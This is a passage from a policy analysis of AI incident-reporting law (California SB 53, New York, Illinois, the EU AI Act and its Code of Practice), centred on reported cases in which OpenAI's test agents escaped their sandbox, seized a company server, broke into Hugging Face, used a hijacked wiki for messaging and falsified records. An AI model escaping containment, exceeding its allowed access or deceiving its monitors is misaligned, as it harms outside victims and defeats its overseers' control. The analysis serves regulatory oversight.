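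This arithmetic is a strong argument against sending automated flags straight to the police, but a weaker defence of the decision in June 2025. If trained investigators had read the conversations and recommended a referral, as the plaintiffs allege, this user was already much more likely to be dangerous than the user of a typical flagged account. A manager would have needed a reason specific to the case to overrule them, because the investigators already had to allow for the general rate of false alarms.

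### The reviewer whose advice is overruled

A reviewer is responsible for reading the conversations carefully, judging them against the company's criteria, and giving a clear recommendation to someone who can act on it in time. Even if people die months later, a reviewer who did this has done the job, and the person who rejected the recommendation should answer for rejecting it.

Overruled reviewers still have some responsibility. They can ask which criterion the case failed to meet, and appeal if the answer is poor. They can also propose a step short of a police referral, such as reviewing the case again in a month or searching for new accounts by the same person. A reviewer who remembers urging a report, but wrote only that the company "might want to consider" one, has a weaker defence than a reviewer who urged it in writing. Going to the police against the company's decision is a much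 larger step, and whether the law protects an employee who takes it is a separate question.

Ministers summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa because the public assumes that safety staff make safety decisions. If anyone at that meeting had argued for a referral in June, they had to choose between defending a decision they thought was wrong and contradicting their employer in front of four ministers. A company should send the person who made the decision to such meetings.

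A written record of the disagreement would make this easier. A paragraph would be enough if it gave the evidence, the recommendation, the name of the person who decided, the criterion that was not met, and what new information would reopen the case. It would prove what the reviewer advised before anyone knew the outcome. Without it, the reviewer has to rely on colleagues' memories or on anonymous sources in a newspaper.

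The company's interest is more mixed. Its lawyers may dislike such a note because plaintiffs could use it to show that the company knew of the danger and chose to accept it. But a note could also help the company defend itself. OpenAI denies that reputation influenced its decision, and the best evidence for that would be a note from June 2025 in which the person who decided applied the threshold to the facts. Leaving the disagreement unrecorded would not have hidden it, because about a dozen employees were in the discussion.

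These records would also let a company test its threshold for calling the police. If it rechecks every overruled recommendation after six months, it may learn whether managers are too cautious or reviewers are too quick to suggest a referral. It should also check the accepted recommendations, including what happened to people it reported wrongly. Otherwise reviewers will learn that recommending a referral is always the safe choice for them, because government officials are unlikely to question them about a police visit to a harmless user.

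## California's incident-reporting law

Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has required frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. The law sets the threshold for reporting failures of AI models, whereas OpenAI set its own threshold for telling the police about a dangerous ChatGPT user. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), the law defines "critical safety incident" so narrowly that no known break-in by AI agents has clearly met the definition.

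### What a developer must report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is *large* if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but several of the law's other duties, and all of its fines, apply only to large ones.

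Four kinds of event count as a critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

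A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

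The developer must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The 24-hour rule is less useful than it looks, because it applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. Three of the four categories require that someone has already been harmed. If a model were about to hurt someone for the first time, SB 53 would require a warning within a day only if the event also met the test for the fourth category, deception.

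The law also leaves open whose knowledge counts as the developer's discovery. An on-call engineer may understand what has happened days before an executive hears of it, and a company could argue for either date. A cautious safety lead would count the reporting deadline from when the first employee recognised the problem and record that time.

An incident report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of its own models. A developer could fit all of this into a paragraph. It need not say who knew about the danger, who decided to carry on, or whether anyone gave a warning. The developer may amend the report later but does not have to, which is a weakness given how much Anthropic had to correct in its first account of its own break-ins.

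The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports and may review those that members of the public submit through the same system. The Act gives the office no power to demand documents or question staff, so if a report lacks detail, the office can do little more than ask for a better one.

### What a developer must disclose about itself

Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, four of which concern how the company makes decisions. The company must describe the internal governance practices that ensure it carries out the rest of the framework. It must also describe how it reviews risk assessments before releasing a model or using it extensively internally, how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and how it manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

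None of this obliges a company to name the person in charge, and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework does not.

A large developer must also comply with the framework it publishes, so the state can judge the company by an escalation procedure that a safety lead helped to write. This gives the written procedure more force, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep it vague. A promise to "respond appropriately" to alarms is much easier to meet than a promise to pause a test within 30 minutes.

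SB 53 sets no minimum standard for the content of a developer's safety framework. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that a developer could in effect declare the risks unimportant and do almost nothing about them. A developer can also drop a commitment by publishing a new version of the framework. It must publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification, but it does not need the state to accept that justification.

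Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries are due every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule. They could be the most valuable documents the state receives, because companies tend to use their most capable models internally before anyone else can. But a company that makes fewer assessments will have less to report.

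Under the Act, the office must limit access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The office and the attorney general may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the Act contains no matching permission for the summaries.

The ban on false statements is broader than the reporting duty because it also covers what a company says voluntarily. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. Statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. Whoever drafts a blog post about an incident should therefore check it as carefully as a legal filing, even if the law did not require a report.

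Only the attorney general can sue to enforce these rules, for up to $1 million per violation. A single fine would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that could receive one. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold still have to report incidents, but the Act sets no penalty if they don't.

### Was the Hugging Face break-in reportable?

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines whether California's law required OpenAI to report that its models had broken into Hugging Face. About ten days after OpenAI admitted the break-in, Arnold and Llerena still considered this doubtful.

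The incident caused too little known harm to fit three of the four categories. Nobody is known to have died or suffered a bodily injury, which rules out the categories for model weights and loss of control. The category for catastrophic risks comes closer, since the agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But Arnold and Llerena read that category as requiring mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, and the financial harm was limited.

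That leaves deception, where every part of the definition must be met.

The agents certainly got past OpenAI's controls, but it is less clear whether they deceived anyone, since controls can be defeated without deception. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might just have used every available means to complete their task, and nothing public then showed whether they had tried to hide what they did. The evidence for deception grew in August, when METR reported that agents had falsified parts of the record. However, the falsifications it found were small experiments, and the law requires deception aimed at the developer's controls or monitoring.

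The law's exception for tests probably does not exempt OpenAI from reporting. It covers only tests designed to elicit this deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking on assigned tasks. Arnold and Llerena consider this part of the definition arguably met. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exception more broadly, as covering the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running.

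They think the last part, a "materially increased catastrophic risk", is the hardest to satisfy. A model that can hack by itself could do more damage than one that cannot, but most improvements in AI also increase the damage a model could do. An intrusion that causes little financial loss is also far less severe than one that kills 50 people.

One could reasonably reply that the law sets no baseline for the increase in risk. Before July, few people had seen firm evidence that hundreds of agents would join an unauthorised attack on a real company. Anyone who learned this should have raised their estimate of the risk of a billion-dollar attack, perhaps by a lot. On this view, the break-in was reportable if the agents' behaviour counted as deception.

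California officials took the narrower view and said the break-in fell below the threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* and Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). A court might disagree, but someone would first have to bring a case.

Arnold and Llerena's main complaint is that, under the definition, a developer owes officials a report only after establishing that its model deceived it and has become more dangerous. Officials need the report to find out whether either is true. In practice, the company alone judges whether both conditions are met, possibly on the advice of a safety lead whose managers would prefer not to report.

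The state would have learned little from a compulsory report in this case. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, when it found the stolen Hugging Face credentials, its report was due by 4 August. By then, OpenAI had published more than the form requires.

### Changing one fact at a time

The table keeps everything else about the break-in the same and changes a single fact.

| Changed fact | Would a report be mandatory? | Why |
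|---|---|---|
| The attack causes one person a bodily injury | Almost certainly | Loss of control has caused an injury, and the law sets no minimum severity |
| The attack destroys property worth more than $1 billion | Yes | A catastrophic risk has come true |
| The attack wipes $2 billion off a company's share value | No | Lost share value does not count as property damage |
| The agents copy OpenAI's model weights to an outside server | No | Stolen weights count only if death or injury results |
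| The agents feed false records to OpenAI's monitors to hide the attack | Disputed | This settles the question of deception but not of increased risk |
| The agents also gain control of a power grid and leave it alone | Disputed | This largely settles the question of increased risk but not of deception |
| The agents do the same things during ordinary research | Disputed | This removes the argument about tests, but the other two remain |

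SB 53 requires developers to report stolen model weights only if someone is hurt as a result, even though a thief could run the model without its developer's safeguards. Arnold and Llerena argue that developers should have to report a model's theft, or a loss of control over it, even if no harm has followed. The law's separate whistleblower rules already use a slightly wider definition, in which damage to property is enough.

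Without an injury or enormous damage, at least two facts would have had to be different for OpenAI to owe a report. If the agents had reached the power grid and deceived OpenAI's monitors, the company would have had great difficulty arguing that it owed none.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A company can also break SB 53 without any incident, by failing to follow its own framework. In February 2026, about a month after the law took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating the law in this way (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

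The accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with that rating in case they deceive people, sabotage safety research or hide what they can do. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, and its Safety Advisory Group, the committee that reviews releases, had agreed. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model.

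Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, considered the wording unambiguous. The Midas Project also doubted the tests, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on substitute measures.

The timing of the clarification is the weakest part of OpenAI's defence. SB 53 lets a company change its framework easily, so OpenAI could have fixed the wording before the release. Instead, it explained the wording alongside the model that raised the problem, which invited suspicion that it had chosen the reading to fit the model. OpenAI may still have been right about what its drafters meant.

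SB 53 exempts false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but it has no such exemption for failing to comply with the framework. If the Midas Project's reading is correct, OpenAI broke the law even if everyone on the Safety Advisory Group sincerely believed otherwise.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. It gave no opinion on which reading was right.

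### What the public can see

California has a confidential online portal for incident reports and summaries of internal risk. Its introductory page, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, had no published reports or official summaries in August 2026. The first official summary is not due until 2027.

From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an annual account of the incidents it has reviewed. The account will contain only anonymous, combined information, and the office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The incident reports themselves are exempt from California's public records law, so journalists and victims cannot use it to obtain them.

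An outsider therefore can't tell whether developers have filed no reports or several. The annual summary may not help much either. If it lists incidents without naming the companies, readers won't know whether a company that announced a failure in a blog post also reported it, or whether the report matched the post.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed public report might show attackers how to repeat the incident, and companies will probably be franker with an office that keeps their reports private. But confidentiality makes accountability depend on how well the office reviews the reports, and the office is an emergency service that has only recently begun to handle AI.

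### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will take effect at the start of 2027. Both define a critical safety incident the same way California's law does, according to Arnold and Llerena, so a company that did not have to report the Hugging Face break-in to California would not have to report it to New York or Illinois either.

| State | Deadline | Recipient | Main powers | Start |
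|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services | Office may share incident reports; attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York | 72 hours | An office within the Department of Financial Services | Attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Start of 2027 |
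| Illinois | 72 hours | A state agency | The agency may be unable to share what it learns about internal use | Start of 2027 |

A 72-hour reporting deadline would be valuable if the definition of a reportable incident included near misses. On 27 June, on-call staff at OpenAI established that agents under test were moving around the company's network. If a law had required OpenAI to report this near miss within 72 hours of the discovery, the report would have been due by 30 June, eleven days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Under California's 15-day limit, it would have been due by 12 July, when the attack was already under way.

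New York's RAISE Act is also weaker on whistleblowing. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the act lacks the whistleblower protections common in similar laws. An employee who disagrees with the company's decision not to report would have less support under New York's law than under California's.

### Proposals to widen the duty

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*; Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information.

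This wording would cover the Hugging Face break-in, in which agents got past another company's security and downloaded private code. It would also cover some near misses, because the conduct only has to be capable of causing the harm. It would not cover the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own server on 26 June, because no third party was involved. It also would not cover the eleven months when Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were off on its feedback platforms, because a safeguard had failed but no model had misbehaved.

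OpenAI's emphasis on unreleased models is also a little misplaced. SB 53 already covers incidents during internal use and requires developers to say in their reports whether an incident involved internal use. The Hugging Face case fell outside the law mainly because it caused too little harm.

People who remembered OpenAI's earlier lobbying were unimpressed. The company had fought a stricter bill in 2024, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, and backed SB 53 only after he signed it. Calvin found OpenAI's talk of supporting the law "a little funny" but welcomed the request, because many policymakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before its release. OpenAI would gain if its competitors also had to reveal their failures, as would Anthropic, which had proposed a disclosure rule in June, but that does not make the request wrong.

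State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, has grown more critical of the compromise behind it. In July he told KQED that he still thought the law was strong but unfinished. Pho reports that by September he was calling the choice of the narrower law a mistake.

On 18 September, Newsom ordered state officials to recommend changes within two months. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked them to consider a definition of critical safety incident that included "a range of loss-of-control incidents", specifically those that large developers had recently disclosed. It also asked about placing independent inspectors inside the companies and a "kill switch" for frontier models. The order did not change what developers must report.

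The recommendations came out on 18 November. They include wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout a model's development, and state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

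Correcting the definition requires new legislation because officials cannot do it themselves. SB 53 requires an annual review of which models and companies it covers, but not of which incidents those companies must report. Arnold and Llerena want regulators to have limited authority to revise the list of incidents, since a surprising event may become routine within a year and new kinds of incident may emerge that nobody anticipated.

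Arnold and Llerena would base the reporting duty on what would most change the government's understanding of the risks, including unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in fields such as biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. GovAI recommends covering near misses and requiring independent investigations of serious cases. It also recommends that developers preserve specified data and record more reliably which agent did what, which would have made METR's review of the Hugging Face break-in easier.

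Reports of near misses could help find new risks, show whether safeguards work and help insurers estimate risk. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists these among the purposes of incident reporting.

Recent voluntary disclosures also strengthen the case for a duty to report. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

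The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace took a more patient view in November. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), whose lead writer was Scott Singer, presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and the state checks what they say. Singer's team argues that how officials first choose to sort and use incident information will matter for years, and that California will need to ensure it receives enough. One contributor has since moved to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, and two others to Anthropic and OpenAI, which may have to file them.

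### The case against wide reporting duties

The main worry about reporting near misses is that nobody could read all the reports, and it applies to any broad reporting duty. Anthropic's scan of its own records flagged millions of them, and further review left only the four break-ins it already knew about. If a law required companies to report everything suspicious, those four would be hard to find among the rest. Officials would either ignore most reports or hire a great many people to read them.

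Reporting also takes time when a company has little to spare. A detailed report due within 72 hours could pull away the engineers who understand an attack and are needed to stop it. Arnold and Llerena propose requiring a simple notice at first and a full account after the company has dealt with the incident. They would require a rapid, detailed report only for the most dangerous events.

The most serious objection is that companies may stop searching their old records if they have to report whatever they find. GovAI suggests trying a "safe harbor" that would give some legal protection to developers that report early and candidly. Arnold and Llerena would require a minimum standard of risk assessment, so that a company could not avoid reporting by remaining ignorant. They would also let companies combine and anonymise some reports.

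Anonymous reporting and a safe harbor can both weaken accountability. The industry can learn about a type of failure from anonymous reports, but it can't tell which company keeps having it. A safe harbor that covered the company's decisions before the incident, as well as its report afterwards, could protect the managers who ignored a warning. It would be better to limit the protection to the act of reporting.

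A wider definition might also be impossible to agree on. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points to a 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, the United States still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. Singer's team also worries more generally that governments that respond too early to a fast-changing technology may be stuck with ineffective rules.

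These arguments are reasons to design a wider duty carefully, but they are weak reasons to keep SB 53's threshold. The present report has four items and takes very little effort to file, so there is little reason to reserve it for mass casualties. A sensible next step would be to require a short notice whenever a model leaves its test environment or gains access to somebody else's systems. A safety lead could apply that rule quickly, without deciding whether a model was being deceptive or whether the risk of catastrophe had materially increased.

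The federal government may act on incident reporting before California does. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and put the defence official Emil Michael in charge of designing a process for doing so. SB 53 allows California's Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with federal rules or guidance in place of state requirements if the federal standards are about as strict or stricter. Those federal standards need not require a report to California, so the state could learn of a local company's failure from the federal government, or not at all.

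## The EU's reporting rules and first enforcement steps

The European Union's AI Act comes closer than California's law to covering a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. It doesn't require mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage, and an accompanying code of practice gives companies five days to report a serious cyberattack by one of their models. However, the Act exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's models attacked outsiders during tests. In early December 2026 the European Commission, which enforces these rules, was reportedly preparing formal investigations of both companies, while lawyers disagreed about whether the Act applied.

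### The duties in the Act

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". This means a risk that is specific to the most capable models and could spread widely, affecting public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026, *Global AI Governance Overview*). The Act presumes that a model carries such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

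Article 55 gives the providers of these models four duties, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Providers must test their models for systemic risks, assess and reduce those risks, track and report serious incidents, and secure the models against hackers and physical intruders. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), but the Commission could not enforce them for another year.

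A provider must report serious incidents, and possible measures to correct them, "without undue delay". The report goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and to national authorities where appropriate. The Act does not set a deadline in days.

DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, quotes the legal definition of a serious incident. It is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of the following:

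1. a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
2. a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
3. an infringement of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
4. serious harm to property or the environment.

A single death counts as a reportable incident, as does serious damage to property of any value. The list of reportable incidents does not include a break-in that only exposes data. To treat one as reportable, the Commission would have to argue that copying a company's private code seriously harmed its property, or that exposing personal data infringed a fundamental right, and a company could dispute either argument.

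DLA Piper adds that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. The Commission drafted guidance on them in September 2025, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) describes it as guidance for a separate duty, which applies to "high-risk" AI systems. A safety lead at a frontier developer therefore cannot rely on the guidance, though it can help in interpreting the terms.

### What signing the Code changes

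The Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 to explain how providers can meet these duties. Independent experts wrote it over nine months, with comments from companies and civil society. Its Safety and Security chapter covers models with systemic risk, and its lead writers expected only about 5 to 15 companies to need it.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

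Signing is voluntary and does not change a company's duties under Article 55. Meta, which did not sign, has the same duties as OpenAI but must show in some other way that it meets them. The European Commission (2025) says providers can rely on the chapter to comply with the Act, and CSET expects signatories to have less paperwork and more legal certainty.

Following the Code protects a company only partly. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) write in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The Commission could therefore act against a company that had followed the Code faithfully, although that would be awkward after encouraging companies to rely on it. A signatory that misses one of the Code's deadlines has not automatically broken the law, but the Commission can use that deadline, which the company accepted, to judge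 whether there was "undue delay".

### Who owns a risk

The companies' public frameworks rarely name the person responsible for a given danger. Commitment 8 of the Code requires signatories to decide who is responsible. The full text is in the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the *Safety & Security Chapter*.

A signatory must assign four kinds of work: overseeing how the company manages severe risks, owning those risks, monitoring the people who own them, and independently checking that the system works. The Code describes one way of dividing this work that the Commission will presume to be adequate. In that division, a board committee oversees risk management. Executives who run research or product development own the risks their work creates and delegate parts of that ownership to the managers below them. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors the risk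 owners and must not also run research or products. An audit chief or someone similar reports to the board on whether the system is adequate.

The person who owns a risk also manages the response to a serious incident. Under this model, the executive whose department ran a dangerous test is accountable for the test and the response, and the safety lead is accountable for the quality of the monitoring. This seems fairer than blaming whoever has "safety" in their job title. It also gives research executives a personal reason to listen to warnings.

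OpenAI's board committee fits the first part of the model well. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer fits less well. Jared Kaplan was also the company's chief science officer when he took the post in 2024, and under the Code's model an executive responsible for research cannot do the monitoring. Anthropic may have given that work to someone else, or it may argue that its own structure is just as good, which the Code allows.

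Signatories must describe their division of responsibility in their safety framework and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. The AI Office may therefore know who is responsible for a risk at OpenAI even though the public does not.

The Code also requires boards to monitor whether these people have enough staff, money, computing power and access to information. OpenAI's leaders lacked the last of these when they handled the server intrusion of 5 July 2026.

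The last part of Commitment 8 concerns "a healthy risk culture". The Code lists signs of one that an outsider could check, such as whether anonymous surveys find staff comfortable raising concerns, whether managers act on internal reports, and whether the company avoids retaliating against people who give the authorities information about severe risks. These are only examples, so a company could do badly on several and still claim to comply. But a safety lead could reasonably ask for the survey results before an incident, when nobody yet has a reason to dispute them.

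### Deadlines, contents and records

Commitment 9 replaces "without undue delay" with fixed periods for the first report.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the copying out of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
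| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

A company has longer to report a death than a cyberattack, probably because an attack can spread before officials hear of it.

The reporting period starts on the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The company need only suspect "with reasonable likelihood" that the model caused the harm, which requires less certainty than California's test for deception. The Code, like California's law, does not specify whose awareness counts.

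OpenAI found the stolen Hugging Face credentials on 20 July, so its first report would have been due by 25 July. Anthropic had identified three incidents by 24 July, so its deadline would have been 29 July, the day before it announced them. Foo (2026) reported for Reuters that, according to EU officials, both companies had informed them before going public. The officials did not give the dates, so the public cannot tell whether Anthropic reported on time.

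The five-day rule may also have applied earlier, because it is not expressly limited to attacks on outsiders. On 5 July, OpenAI's responders found that agents had taken administrator control of one of the company's servers. If that was a "serious cybersecurity breach", a report was due by 10 July, one day before the agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI could argue that the damage had stayed inside the company and that engineers had replaced the server within hours.

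The first report must cover the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the company's response, and any action the company recommends to the authorities. The company must also record anything it does not yet know. It then updates the report at least every four weeks until the incident is over, and sends a final version within 60 days after that. The final version adds an analysis of the root cause, including any safeguards that failed, and any related patterns the company has noticed, such as near misses.

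The EU rules require much more than the "short and plain statement" that California requires, but they do not expressly require a company to report who received a warning or who decided to continue. A careful official could learn those facts by tracing the chain of events. For example, OpenAI could hardly explain the path to Hugging Face properly without mentioning that its on-call staff had advised continuing the test on 27 June.

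Signatories do not have to report near misses separately, but they must give the AI Office a Model Report on each model they put on the market, explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. If a near miss involving that model or a similar one seriously undermines this reasoning, the signatory must revise the report and send the new version within five business days of finishing it. The AI Office may therefore eventually learn of a near miss, but probably too late to act on it.

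Signatories must keep records gathered under Commitment 9 for at least five years from the date of the incident or the document, whichever is later. Samwald and colleagues explain that by the time a company learns of an incident, useful evidence is often scattered, overwritten or gone. Companies therefore have to start recording before anything goes wrong. A safety lead should probably read this requirement broadly and keep notes on alarms that staff examined and dismissed, since those turned out to matter most at OpenAI.

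In November 2025, the Commission published a form for reporting serious incidents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this with European data-protection law, under which reporting a data breach does not automatically lead to a penalty, but adds that it is not yet clear whether the principle will hold in practice.

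### What the Commission can do

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to investigate and punish providers of general-purpose models.

It can begin by asking for documents and information. Under *Article 91*, reproduced by RGPD, the AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company, and a scientific panel advising the Commission can also prompt a request. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, if the company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one, and the company then risks a fine for failing to answer.

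The AI Office can test a model itself if the information it has gathered is insufficient to judge whether the company complies, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*. It must first consult a board of member states' representatives. The European Commission's *Article 92* says the Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing and may request access to the model, including its source code.

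The Commission can then require a company to comply with its duties or reduce a risk. In serious cases, it can restrict a model's sale in the EU or require the company to withdraw the model.

Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies once turnover passes €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, far above California's limit.

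The Commission can impose a fine on the same scale for an answer that is incorrect, incomplete or misleading. This may be the most important provision for the people who draft answers. A company's lawyers can reply on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for what they write. Anthropic later had to correct its first public account of its break-ins. That account would have been much riskier as a reply to the Commission.

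The Commission may not have enough people to use these powers well. In 2025, the Code's lead writers urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff and said existing employees constantly faced urgent deadlines.

### From voluntary briefings to formal requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests of some kind.

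Most of these concerned copyright. The Commission sent its safety questions only to some developers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission already had a close dialogue with others. She wanted to know how companies prevent people or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release.

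In September, attention turned to whether OpenAI was reporting everything it should. Outside researchers had discovered that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki for two months and used it to exchange some 18,000 messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reported that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier had confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report on the case but would not say when. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had not reported the wiki. Both articles draw on the same warning by Regnier that incident reports are not a "tick-box" exercise, so one outlet may have misunderstood which incident he meant.

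Euractiv's main story was about a different case, in which researchers alleged that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a public library of software, in May and tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. A Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on this. OpenAI said that the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the allegation.

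OpenAI did formally report the Hugging Face break-in. Euractiv inferred that the company was reading "serious incident" narrowly, as covering only its worst case. That reading may be legally correct, since nobody has shown that the wiki or RubyGems suffered serious harm. But outsiders discovered both of those incidents, which shows the limit of any system in which the company must notice an incident before it reports one.

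The Commission's interest in the break-ins became public in October. The AI Office had found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered insufficient and had sent both companies requests for information, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which relied on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Virkkunen did not name the companies in her speeches that month, but she said that the first requests to leading developers covered whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

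According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), which summarises a report by the news service Rapporteur, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security. The newsletter adds that the Commission also asked about claims that new models are becoming harder to monitor. None of the questions made public concerns who knew of the early warnings at OpenAI or who approved the restart on 7 July, but the full requests are not public and may go further.

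In an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk also describes, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell called for the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. They pointed out that the most demanding rules depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

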